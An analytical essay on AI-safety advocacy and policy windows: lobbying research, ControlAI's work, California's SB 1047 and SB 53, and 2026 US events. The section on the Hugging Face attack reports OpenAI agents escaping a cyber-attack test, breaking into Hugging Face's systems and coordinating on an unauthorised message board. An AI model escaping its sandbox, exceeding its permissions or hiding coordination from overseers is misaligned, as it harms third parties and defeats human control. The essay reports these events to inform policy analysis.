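Much of the research asks researchers and officials what they think gets evidence used. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) found 145 studies from July 2000 to September 2012, mostly about health. Collaboration was reported as a help in 49 of them, and relationships with policymakers in 39. When the reviewers grouped related factors, contact and collaboration were reported as a help in 98 studies, about two-thirds of the total.

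They call relationships and collaboration the most frequently mentioned help, but that ranking depends on how the factors are grouped. The most common single factor was the availability of research, which 65 studies mentioned, and 99 studies mentioned the wider group that includes it.

These are also counts of mentions, so a small survey in which people agree that trust matters counts for as much as a long observation of a ministry. Of the 145 studies, 109 reported people's perceptions, while 14 used documentary proof of how officials used evidence and 11 used observation. Researchers wrote 137 of the reports, and only three had a policymaker as an author. When a ministry ignores a researcher's work, the researcher may find it easier to blame a lack of contact than the work itself. Oliver and colleagues were surprised that the answers were so similar across such different countries and policy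 areas, and suspect that similar methods produced them.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since an official may become friendly with a researcher after using her report. The review is good evidence that people who work between research and government think relationships matter, but it doesn't show which of the four kinds of help they had in mind.

### Doing an ally's work

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This long puzzled political scientists, because visiting supporters wastes the client's money if the aim is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that the aim is usually to help those legislators do more of what they already want to do. A legislator has to work to influence a bill, but she cares about several issues and her office is short of time. A lobbyist specialises in one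 issue and can give her analysis, drafting and news about how other members will vote.

Hall and Deardorff model this in the way economists model a household's budget. In a simplified version, let $E$ be the hours her office has, and measure progress on AI ($P_a$) and on everything else ($P_o$) in hours of work. Without help, the office's limit is $P_a+P_o=E$. A lobbyist can help in two ways:

$$\text{gift of } g \text{ hours:}\quad P_a+P_o=E+g$$

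$$\text{match of } m \text{ hours per hour:}\quad \frac{P_a}{1+m}+P_o=E$$

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 staff hours a month and spends 10 of them on AI. A group writes a speech about AI that would have taken her staff those 10 hours. If she keeps dividing their time in the same proportions, only one of the saved hours will go back into AI and nine will go to other subjects. Now suppose the group instead works one hour for every hour her staff spend on AI. The staff's 10 hours then produce 20 hours of progress, and she may move staff onto AI from other subjects because each hour there achieves twice as much. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is closer to this second case, which works like a matching grant, because a lobbyist can't introduce a bill or bargain with colleagues on a member's behalf.

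The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with productive offices, such as committee leaders, and mostly leave opponents and undecided members alone. It also explains why legislators meet with think tanks and public interest groups that can't offer votes or donations. These groups can supply research, and often have a better reputation for accuracy than companies do.

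ControlAI's work on Alex Sobel's amendment to the government's cyber security bill fits Hall and Deardorff's theory well, because the group helped with the drafting and a willing MP tabled the amendment, which the group could not do itself. Its cold approaches to lawmakers with no known interest in AI don't fit, because the theory predicts that lobbying of uncommitted legislators will be rare and produce little extra effort from them. The small number of ControlAI's signatories who became active is consistent with little extra effort. But Hall and Deardorff describe a Congress where most groups can already tell who their allies are. Advocates on a new issue don't yet know this, and may have to brief a hundred people to find the five whose work is worth subsidising.

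Their paper is mainly theory, supported by patterns that earlier researchers had found. Zelizer's randomised briefings mostly influenced members who had often backed the same sponsor's bills, which is at least consistent with the theory.

### Advisers inside the office

A fellowship programme goes further by putting a specialist inside the legislature, usually for about a year. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers at NASA, describes her fellowship in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025). The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) recruited her for a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows in August 2023, and she flew to Washington 12 days after the job offer. In Senator Mark Kelly's office she analysed AI bills, met companies and constituents, trained staff to use AI, and worked on space and aviation.

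Wagstaff, who had never written a bill, helped write one for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. The office then needed a Republican to co-lead it. One Republican office pointed out that Kelly wasn't on the Commerce Committee, another was busy with a different AI topic, and a third asked whether the campaign could cost nothing. Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and the two senators introduced the bill in July 2024. It was reintroduced in May 2025, merged with a similar bill, with no national strategy or funding. In July 2025 the Commerce Committee still hadn't acted on it.

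Her work let the office write a bill and find a partner in the other party, but it wasn't enough to get the bill through a committee. The bill also concerned public education about AI, which is far removed from controls on the most capable systems. Still, offices clearly want this kind of help. Wagstaff says AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings.

The fellows' funding is controversial. Politico reported in 2023 that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, had helped to fund the AAAS group. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risk, had funded fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed in congressional offices and agencies. Some critics feared that the companies' influence would lead to weak rules, while others worried that the foundation's focus on extinction would draw attention away from AI's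 present harms.

A funder could influence advice without instructing anyone. If it prefers applicants who share its view of AI, or supports a programme that does, the advice will lean towards that view even if the fellows are sincere. But the senator chooses the priorities (Wagstaff took her list of ideas to Kelly for ranking), and many offices would have no specialist without outside money.

Because there are fewer fellows than offices that want them, a programme could fairly test how much difference fellows make. When several offices want the same fellow and she would accept any of them, the programme could choose the office at random, then compare the AI bills and hearings of the offices that got a fellow with those of the offices that didn't. Comparing fellows with different funders would be harder, because people choose which programmes to apply to.

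### What clients pay lobbyists for

Lobbying firms in Washington must disclose what each client pays and which lobbyists did the work. Economists have used these records to study whether clients are paying for lobbyists' knowledge or their connections.

In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied former congressional staff who became lobbyists. The revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24 percent when the senator they had worked for left office. Their general skills and knowledge of Congress presumably did not change when the senator left, so the sudden fall suggests that clients had been paying for the connection to the senator.

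The method compares each lobbyist with himself over time. In the working version of the paper, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimate

$$R_{it}=\alpha_i+\beta P_{it}+\theta X_{it}+\gamma_{tpc}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $R_{it}$ is the logarithm of the revenue from all the contracts that lobbyist $i$ worked on in half-year $t$, and $P_{it}$ is the number of his former bosses still in Congress. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs any lasting difference in talent between lobbyists, and $X_{it}$ covers experience. The term $\gamma_{tpc}$ absorbs anything that affected all lobbyists with ties to the same party and chamber, such as Republicans losing the Senate.

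The data include 88 lobbyists whose former boss, a senator, left office between 1998 and 2008. The median former staffer lost about $182,000 a year in revenue as a result. Revenue showed no clear trend before the senator left, dropped in the next half-year, and was still about 20 percent down three years later. Lobbyists who had worked for a departing member of the House saw no significant fall on average. Committee seats made a large difference. Revenue fell 36 percent when the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee, 31 percent when the senator sat on Appropriations, and 35 percent when a departing representative sat on Ways and Means. The researchers found no significant effect when the politician had sat on none of the main budget committees.

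Blanes i Vidal and colleagues see this as evidence against theories based purely on expertise, among which they count Hall and Deardorff's. But some expertise is specific to one politician. A former aide knows which arguments annoy his old boss and which member of her staff reads the memos, and that knowledge loses its value when she leaves office. The result therefore shows that the connection was valuable, but not whether clients used it to get a meeting, to be believed or to offer help better suited to the politician. It also doesn't show that clients benefited from their spending, as the researchers acknowledge.

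Bertrand and colleagues studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. They couldn't observe who knew whom, so they treated a lobbyist's campaign donations to a politician as a sign of a connection. They measured expertise by how narrow a range of issues the lobbyist worked on. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, health lobbyists connected to him became more likely to work on defence, which they would not have done if only expertise mattered.

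Expertise counted for something too. Politicians mostly had ties to lobbyists on their own side, but the lobbyists from the other side were more often specialists, as one would expect if politicians put up with opponents who know something. Both qualities brought in more revenue, with connections doing so more consistently. (The 2011 working paper by Bertrand and colleagues had called the premium for connections "considerably larger".)

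They also found that when an issue became prominent in Congress, specialists in it did not earn a higher return, and lobbyists who had not specialised in it moved in. If AI follows this pattern, a group that has studied loss of control for ten years may find that well-connected generalists have taken most of the appointments with officials when a policy window opens. That would be a reason to make allies among such people beforehand. But the finding is mainly about commercial lobbyists two decades ago, and what a client will pay for isn't necessarily what changes an official's mind.

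### Whom state legislators follow

People a legislator trusts can vouch for an issue without speaking to her, because she can see what they are talking about. Andreu Casas, Jonathan Nagler and colleagues at CSMaP, New York University's centre for the study of social media and politics, looked for this kind of influence in *Bottom Up?* (2026). They collected more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 by state legislators, members of Congress, news outlets and the public. They trained software to label each message by topic and used time-series models to see whose shifts in attention state legislators followed.

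CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) found that state legislators consistently followed members of Congress, and found strong evidence that they also followed the public in their own states. The public's influence was strongest among partisans who pay close attention to state politics. Regional media had a moderate influence, but neither presidents nor national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had a substantial effect.

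So an advocate in a state capital might do better with a senator from that state, or with local party activists, than with a story on national television. However, the study measured attention to all topics over two years before ChatGPT, and tweeting about a subject takes much less trust than sponsoring a bill. An outside event could also have shifted both groups' attention, as in Schiff's study of Congress.

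### Counting ministers' meetings

British departments publish lists of the outside organisations that their ministers meet. lgonza and a co-author, who wrote the favourable evaluation of ControlAI, used these lists and the register of consultant lobbyists to measure the AI industry's access from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They counted at least 530 AI-related meetings across all departments. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry.

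The ratio is sensitive to small changes in who counts as industry. With 28 voices from outside industry, it implies about 244 from industry, or 272 in total, so it doesn't seem to cover all 314 meetings. If a stricter reader moved 15 of the 244 (perhaps industry-funded research bodies) to the non-industry group, the ratio would fall to 5.3 to 1, which is still lopsided.

The evaluation compares these figures with ControlAI's own record of roughly one ministerial meeting, and none at the lead department. ControlAI's other 160 or so meetings were mostly with backbenchers and peers, who don't have to disclose whom they see, so nobody knows how many backbenchers Google met in the same months. Comparing 530 with 160 would set one side's access to ministers against the other side's access to people who mostly can't make policy. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that the comparison isn't like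 for like, that meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and that the lists leave out special advisers and informal contact.

The numbers would be more useful with a record of what each meeting was about and how many requests ministers refused. A company that wants planning permission for a data centre isn't necessarily arguing against safety rules. If companies asked for 600 meetings and campaigners for 30, the imbalance would be mostly because companies have more staff to request meetings.

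Companies have more staff. García Martínez quotes the American advocate Mass_Driver, who counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Only 18 of them worked for OpenAI, and the other three companies have many issues besides AI to lobby about.

### Election money

AI companies and investors have also begun to spend heavily on elections. García Martínez, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Silicon Valley was mobilising up to $200 million through two new super PACs before the 2026 American midterm elections, to unseat politicians who didn't support AI development enough. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two figures aren't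 comparable, because $200 million was the upper end of a plan and $20 million was a single gift. Anthropic is itself a leading developer, so industry money was going to both sides.

Older research on donations gives little guidance here. Hall and Deardorff call the evidence that donations buy votes mixed at best, though they cite one careful study in which farm groups appeared to win votes on the 1985 farm bill for an extra $180 each. The typical donation in this research was well under $1,000, whereas a $10 million campaign against one legislator works by threat, and may most affect legislators who are never attacked. If a state senator drops an AI bill after watching a colleague lose her seat, the decision won't appear on any disclosure form. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after a super PAC attacked a candidate in a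 neighbouring district.

Advocates who rely on trust may not win a legislator's support, because she may believe everything in a briefing and still decide that the bill isn't worth risking her career for.

### Whether to change the message

Advocates disagree about how much to tailor their message to each official. García Martínez wants one message for everybody and advises, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Lawmakers talk to each other, she argues, so they will notice if an advocate's message changes and will stop trusting that advocate. She also argues that advocates who have to alter their message to please someone have given up the chance to convince that person of the real problem.

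Others think each audience needs a different approach. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, advises campaigners to listen first and start from what worries the other person. A health minister and the chair of a defence committee have different powers, and a speaker who opens with extinction may lose the attention of both before reaching anything they could act on. On this view, good preparation includes learning what an official's job involves.

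The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because García Martínez also chooses explanations and examples to suit the person she is meeting. That practice seems uncontroversial. Nobody would defend telling one office that you want faster AI development and another that you want to halt it. Hall and Deardorff note that a lie can ruin a lobbyist, and that legislators can usually discover a group's aims from its testimony and website. The two camps disagree about what a campaigner may leave out. A campaigner who thinks extinction is the main danger might talk only about fraud to one MP and only about China to another. She would have told neither of them anything false, but if they compared notes, each would learn something important about why she came.

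An experiment could test this if it kept following officials after they learned that others had received different messages. Local officials would be suitable because there are many thousands of them. Researchers could randomly assign each official one of three versions of an invitation and briefing: one that opens with extinction, one that opens with the official's own responsibilities but still mentions extinction, or one that leaves extinction out. The request would be the same in all three. A month later, researchers would show every official all three versions and invite them to a second meeting.

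The researchers would have to count everyone they approached, including people who refused the first meeting. Suppose they approach 100 officials in each group. In one group, 20 accept the briefing that opens with extinction and 18 of them come back. In the other, 40 accept the briefing that omits it and 15 come back. Omitting extinction would look twice as effective after the first month and slightly less effective after the second. If 30 of the 40 came back instead, García Martínez's warning would look exaggerated, at least for this kind of official. A tailored opening followed by the full claim might well do better than either.

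It would also help to know how often officials, unprompted, compare what they have been told. Zelizer found that briefings influenced the officemates of those briefed, which suggests that some do. If most never do, consistency may matter more for ethical than for tactical reasons.

### When the trusted person leaves

Advocates can suddenly lose years of work when politicians lose their seats or staff change jobs. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a caucus of more than 130 Conservative MPs, and according to lgonza and their co-author, the 2024 election cut it to 49. Nine studies in Oliver and colleagues' review identified staff turnover as an obstacle to using evidence. Lobbyists' revenue falls when a senator they have ties to leaves office, which shows how little of a personal connection passes to the successor. Advocates can reduce this risk a little by knowing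 people in several parties and by working with the civil servants and parliamentary researchers who stay on after an election.

Dependence is a slower problem. An office that gets all its drafts from one company's engineers or one safety group may stop noticing what the drafts leave out. Advocates can become dependent too. One who has a minister's private number may drop the demand that would annoy the minister most, for fear of losing that access. Both sides could then describe the relationship as excellent even though the policy had not changed.

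Vouching can also make support look broader than it is. Suppose one MP trusts an adviser, and ten colleagues sign a statement because they trust the MP. Only one of the eleven signatories has examined the argument. If the adviser turns out to be wrong about something, or loses her reputation, all eleven may stop voicing support. They will also struggle in a debate against a well-briefed opponent. Advocates could check for this by asking supporters to explain to a sceptical colleague, in their own words, how people might lose control of an AI system and what evidence would make them worry less. ControlAI could begin with the signatories who never had a briefing.

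## Case histories of windows that opened and closed

An advocate with a trusted ally and a finished draft still needs a moment when government is willing to act. Since 2022, governments have had three good opportunities to make rules for advanced AI. In the first, Britain set up a testing institute and obtained a set of promises from companies. In the second, California passed a law. In the third, Congress had introduced many bills by early December 2026 but had passed no statute on the most capable models. All three opportunities drew a lot of attention, so attention alone doesn't explain why the results differed.

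### 2023: hearings, forums and a summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and officials who had never thought about AI could soon try it themselves. The policy window opened without an accident, after ChatGPT's popularity made the technology visible and well-known people then warned about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

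That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that government should license the most capable models. In September the senators who led the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that included a licensing body. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums that autumn, including the one for which Malo Bourgon wrote his statement about extinction. At the first forum Schumer asked who thought government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Agreeing committed the executives in the room to very little, since he hadn't said what the role would be. In May 2024 his bipartisan group published a roadmap in which it proposed $32 billion a year for research and left most questions about rules to the committees.

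The Senate had a recognised problem and at least the outline of a proposal, but nobody assembled a majority for it. President Biden acted without Congress. His executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a cold war law, to make companies report on their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests.

In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Testing was the remedy already available. Sunak's government had set up a taskforce with £100 million, which became the AI Safety Institute. The institute needed no new law, and the leading companies agreed to let governments test their models. Sunak was both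 the policy entrepreneur promoting the idea and the elected leader who could approve it, which probably explains much of the government's speed.

The European Union went furthest towards binding law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. France, Germany and Italy nearly blocked those duties in November 2023. Without ChatGPT, the EU would most likely still have passed an AI Act, but with much less in it about the most capable models. Britain would probably not have held a safety summit in 2023 without ChatGPT, and a different prime minister might not have held one even with it.

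### The turn towards adoption and security

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. After that the emphasis changed. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India called the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

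Days later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. However, the institute went on studying loss of control, which Kyle mentioned in his Munich speech the same week. Its letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 was about loss of control. The renaming therefore marked a bigger loss for people concerned about bias than for people concerned about losing control of AI. In June 2025 the US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

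Donald Trump's return to office explains part of the turn, since he revoked Biden's order on his first day, but it doesn't explain what happened in Britain. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and six months after winning the election it had not introduced a bill. The government badly wanted growth, and it hoped to attract the same companies it had promised to regulate. It may also have mattered that by early 2025 people had used very capable chatbots for two years without a catastrophe, which made the warnings of 2023 look less urgent than they had at Bletchley. That explanation is plausible but hard to test.

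Most of what lasted from 2023 had not needed a majority vote: an institute, its staff and the companies' written promises. California later turned some of those promises into law.

### California's first bill and its second

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

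Newsom wrote that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. In its June 2025 report, the group accepted that AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, and recommended disclosure by developers, incident reporting, outside verification and protection for whistleblowers.

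Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, which would protect whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added disclosure and incident-reporting requirements. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, including from a model that evades its developer's control |
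| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ training operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over $10^{26}$ training operations, with the main duties on companies that earn over $500 million a year |
| Remedy | A legal duty of reasonable care, a working shutdown and outside audits | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| Largest penalty | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation |
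| Leading companies | Most opposed it, and Anthropic was cautiously favourable | Anthropic endorsed it, and others resisted less |

The remedy changed far more than the problem between SB 1047 and SB 53, although people often describe the change as one of frame, from catastrophe to transparency. The problem is almost the same in both bills, and SB 53 names loss of control more plainly. SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent harm and have their work audited, while SB 53 required them to publish what they planned to do and report when it went wrong. Most of the largest developers had already promised in Seoul to publish such plans.

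Newsom's stated objection doesn't explain the different outcomes either. SB 53 has the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and also excludes smaller models. The companies' objections to legal duties and penalties seem more likely to have influenced him, and renaming the bill would not have resolved those objections.

Still, the frame, content, coalition and expert report all changed within a year, as did national politics. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Wiener therefore made his July amendments just after a large federal threat to them had gone. To isolate the frame's effect, someone would have had to offer Newsom the old duties under the new description, or the new duties in a bill presented as preventing catastrophe.

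New York comes closest to the second of these. Its legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the sponsors agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The bill was about catastrophic harm throughout, but the changes again removed the duty. Two governors are too few to prove much, and Hochul could copy Newsom's law. But both cases suggest that governors could accept a law about catastrophic risk if it required little enough of companies.

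Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto and probably no expert group, so its supporters can reasonably claim some credit for SB 53. Some of SB 1047's content also came back in other bills. IAPP reports that in 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither includes the 2024 bill's shutdown requirement, which reappeared in Washington.

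### April to June 2026: attention before the breach

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House roundtable on 16 April where many members worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI was going to kill anyone in the room, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

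Anthropic and OpenAI then gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees the same week. Members reacted most openly to a different session, in which someone showed them how chatbots with their safeguards removed could help plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, left the session calling it "very scary" and asking for guardrails to keep children safe. The demonstration took only a few minutes of typing and showed him a misuse he could describe to a voter, without anyone having to explain superintelligence to him.

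The companies were the main source of information about their own models, which gave them influence over how officials understood the problem. But officials did not simply do what the companies wanted. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that in May the administration was considering government clearance before the release of some frontier models, and that one of Trump's advisers compared the idea to drug approval. Trump's order in early June asked for much less, letting developers choose whether to submit models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

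Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which had to remove its newer models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public access. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. A bipartisan group of lawmakers demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. This was a binding federal decision about frontier models, but it lasted less than three weeks and rested on a law Congress had written to control exports. The decision is close to what Hemesath and Wenzelburger call an ad-hoc solution.

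### The Hugging Face attack

In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyber attacks. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

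On 23 July House members introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers, including at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, an AI system that hides its capabilities, and loss of control. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary restrict a developer that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

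The bills came so fast that critics thought the sponsors were improvising. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes concern that Lieu and Moran's bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". By contrast, Kingdon's theory predicts that officials who act within days will use something already written.

As the theory predicts, both bills drew on text written before the disclosures. The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July, which Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) pointed out is before either disclosure. The FRONTIER Act came from a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published on 4 June. Moran had also introduced an incident-reporting bill in June. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that, before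 OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency.

| Proposal | Earliest sign of it | Older than OpenAI's disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Draft of 13 July | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Draft of 4 June | Yes |
| Federal system for incident reports (Moran) | Bill introduced in June | Yes |
| Testing by the National Security Agency (Warner) | Proposal made before 21 July | Yes |
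| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders, Casar) | Announcement of 3 September | No earlier draft known |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Announcement of 9 September | No earlier draft known |

The wording of the Kill Switch Act also suggests that its sponsors had a case other than the Hugging Face attack in mind. The bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the attack may not qualify. Yet the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to it. The announcement also mentions the June export controls, which seem more likely to be what the bill was originally about. In an op-ed,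 Lieu argued that Washington had improvised with "a blunt trade instrument" and had nothing between inaction and a total shutdown.

The announcement also shows how supporters can frame the same remedy differently without having to accept each other's reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast. An adviser at the Future of Life Institute called it a national security necessity. ControlAI's Connor Leahy also supported it, and added that the danger of extinction from superintelligence needed more work.

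### What a date can settle

A date stamp can rule out some claims about cause. The text of Lieu and Moran's bill existed on 13 July, so the disclosure on 21 July can't have given them the idea for it. The disclosure could still have affected when they introduced the bill and what they said about it, and they may have rewritten parts in the ten days between the 13 July text and the bill's introduction.

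The dates can't show that the attack would have led nowhere without those drafts, because members of Congress were circulating so many AI proposals in 2026 that a breach in almost any month would have followed a relevant draft. They also can't show how much the attack added. Obernolte and Trahan had been working on their bill for months and would probably have introduced it in the summer or autumn anyway. Lieu and Moran's text looked nearly ready, so the attack may have moved it forward by a few weeks and got it much more coverage.

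A better measure would be support for the same bill before and after the attack, but sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so there is no earlier support to compare. The bill started with five cosponsors, going by the list in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By mid-November it had 11, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is a small gain in a chamber of 435 after four months of extraordinary news, though some members may have held off while leaders negotiated over which bill to back.

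The cases aren't independent of each other either. Wiener, Newsom and Anthropic appear in more than one of them, and proposals from earlier cases reappeared in later ones. The Kill Switch Act has the $100 million training-cost threshold and compulsory shutdown from SB 1047, along with the $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for most incident reports from SB 53. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, as both Californian bills did. Legislative staff may simply have copied convenient numbers, but the appearance of SB 1047's main remedy in Congress two years later suggests that a failed bill can still influence later ones. With only three cases, all connected, nobody can calculate how often prepared proposals succeed.

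### September: warnings from inside the companies

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before 2030. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him, and AI-related stocks fell worldwide the next Monday.

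In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. IAPP relays a report, from people who knew about the talks, that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. If that's accurate, a plain warning about extinction helped to start talks on binding law, an effect that none of the experiments on legislators has tested. Coxon had given up a job to give the warning, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a campaign group's warning offers. But WLRN describes the bill as revived, so Coxon may have restarted work that senators had set aside.

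The senators discussed a standard for companies more than extinction itself. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test products. This was close to the duty Newsom had vetoed. The measure would also have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

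Political conditions for legislation were poor. On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said existing powers were adequate. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said legislation couldn't be rushed, and the House had one working week left before the elections.

On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a separate kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and offered a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Paul was willing to study the danger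 but objected that the remedy covered too much, which is the sort of problem senators can fix in committee but not through the shortcut Kennedy used.

By 29 September the larger talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported early that morning that Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not vote before the election. Later that day Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement under which internal and external auditors would assess the companies' safety. The talks had stalled before the signing, so the signing didn't cause the stall, although senators who knew it was coming may have felt less pressure to agree.

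The accord also shows what was politically possible in this case. The president, who encouraged the industry to police itself, could accept auditors as long as no law required them. If he had wanted a statute, the Senate negotiators might well have finished one, since the majority leader was taking part. This is a guess about one man's influence, but his party controlled both chambers, and his signature was the hardest thing to replace in passing a statute.

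### The November elections and the federal bills

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

That question combines two subjects, and the ballot measures were only about data centres. Voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, which opposes most such regulation, says that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. A promise to stop a data centre doesn't commit a new member to any position on loss of control.

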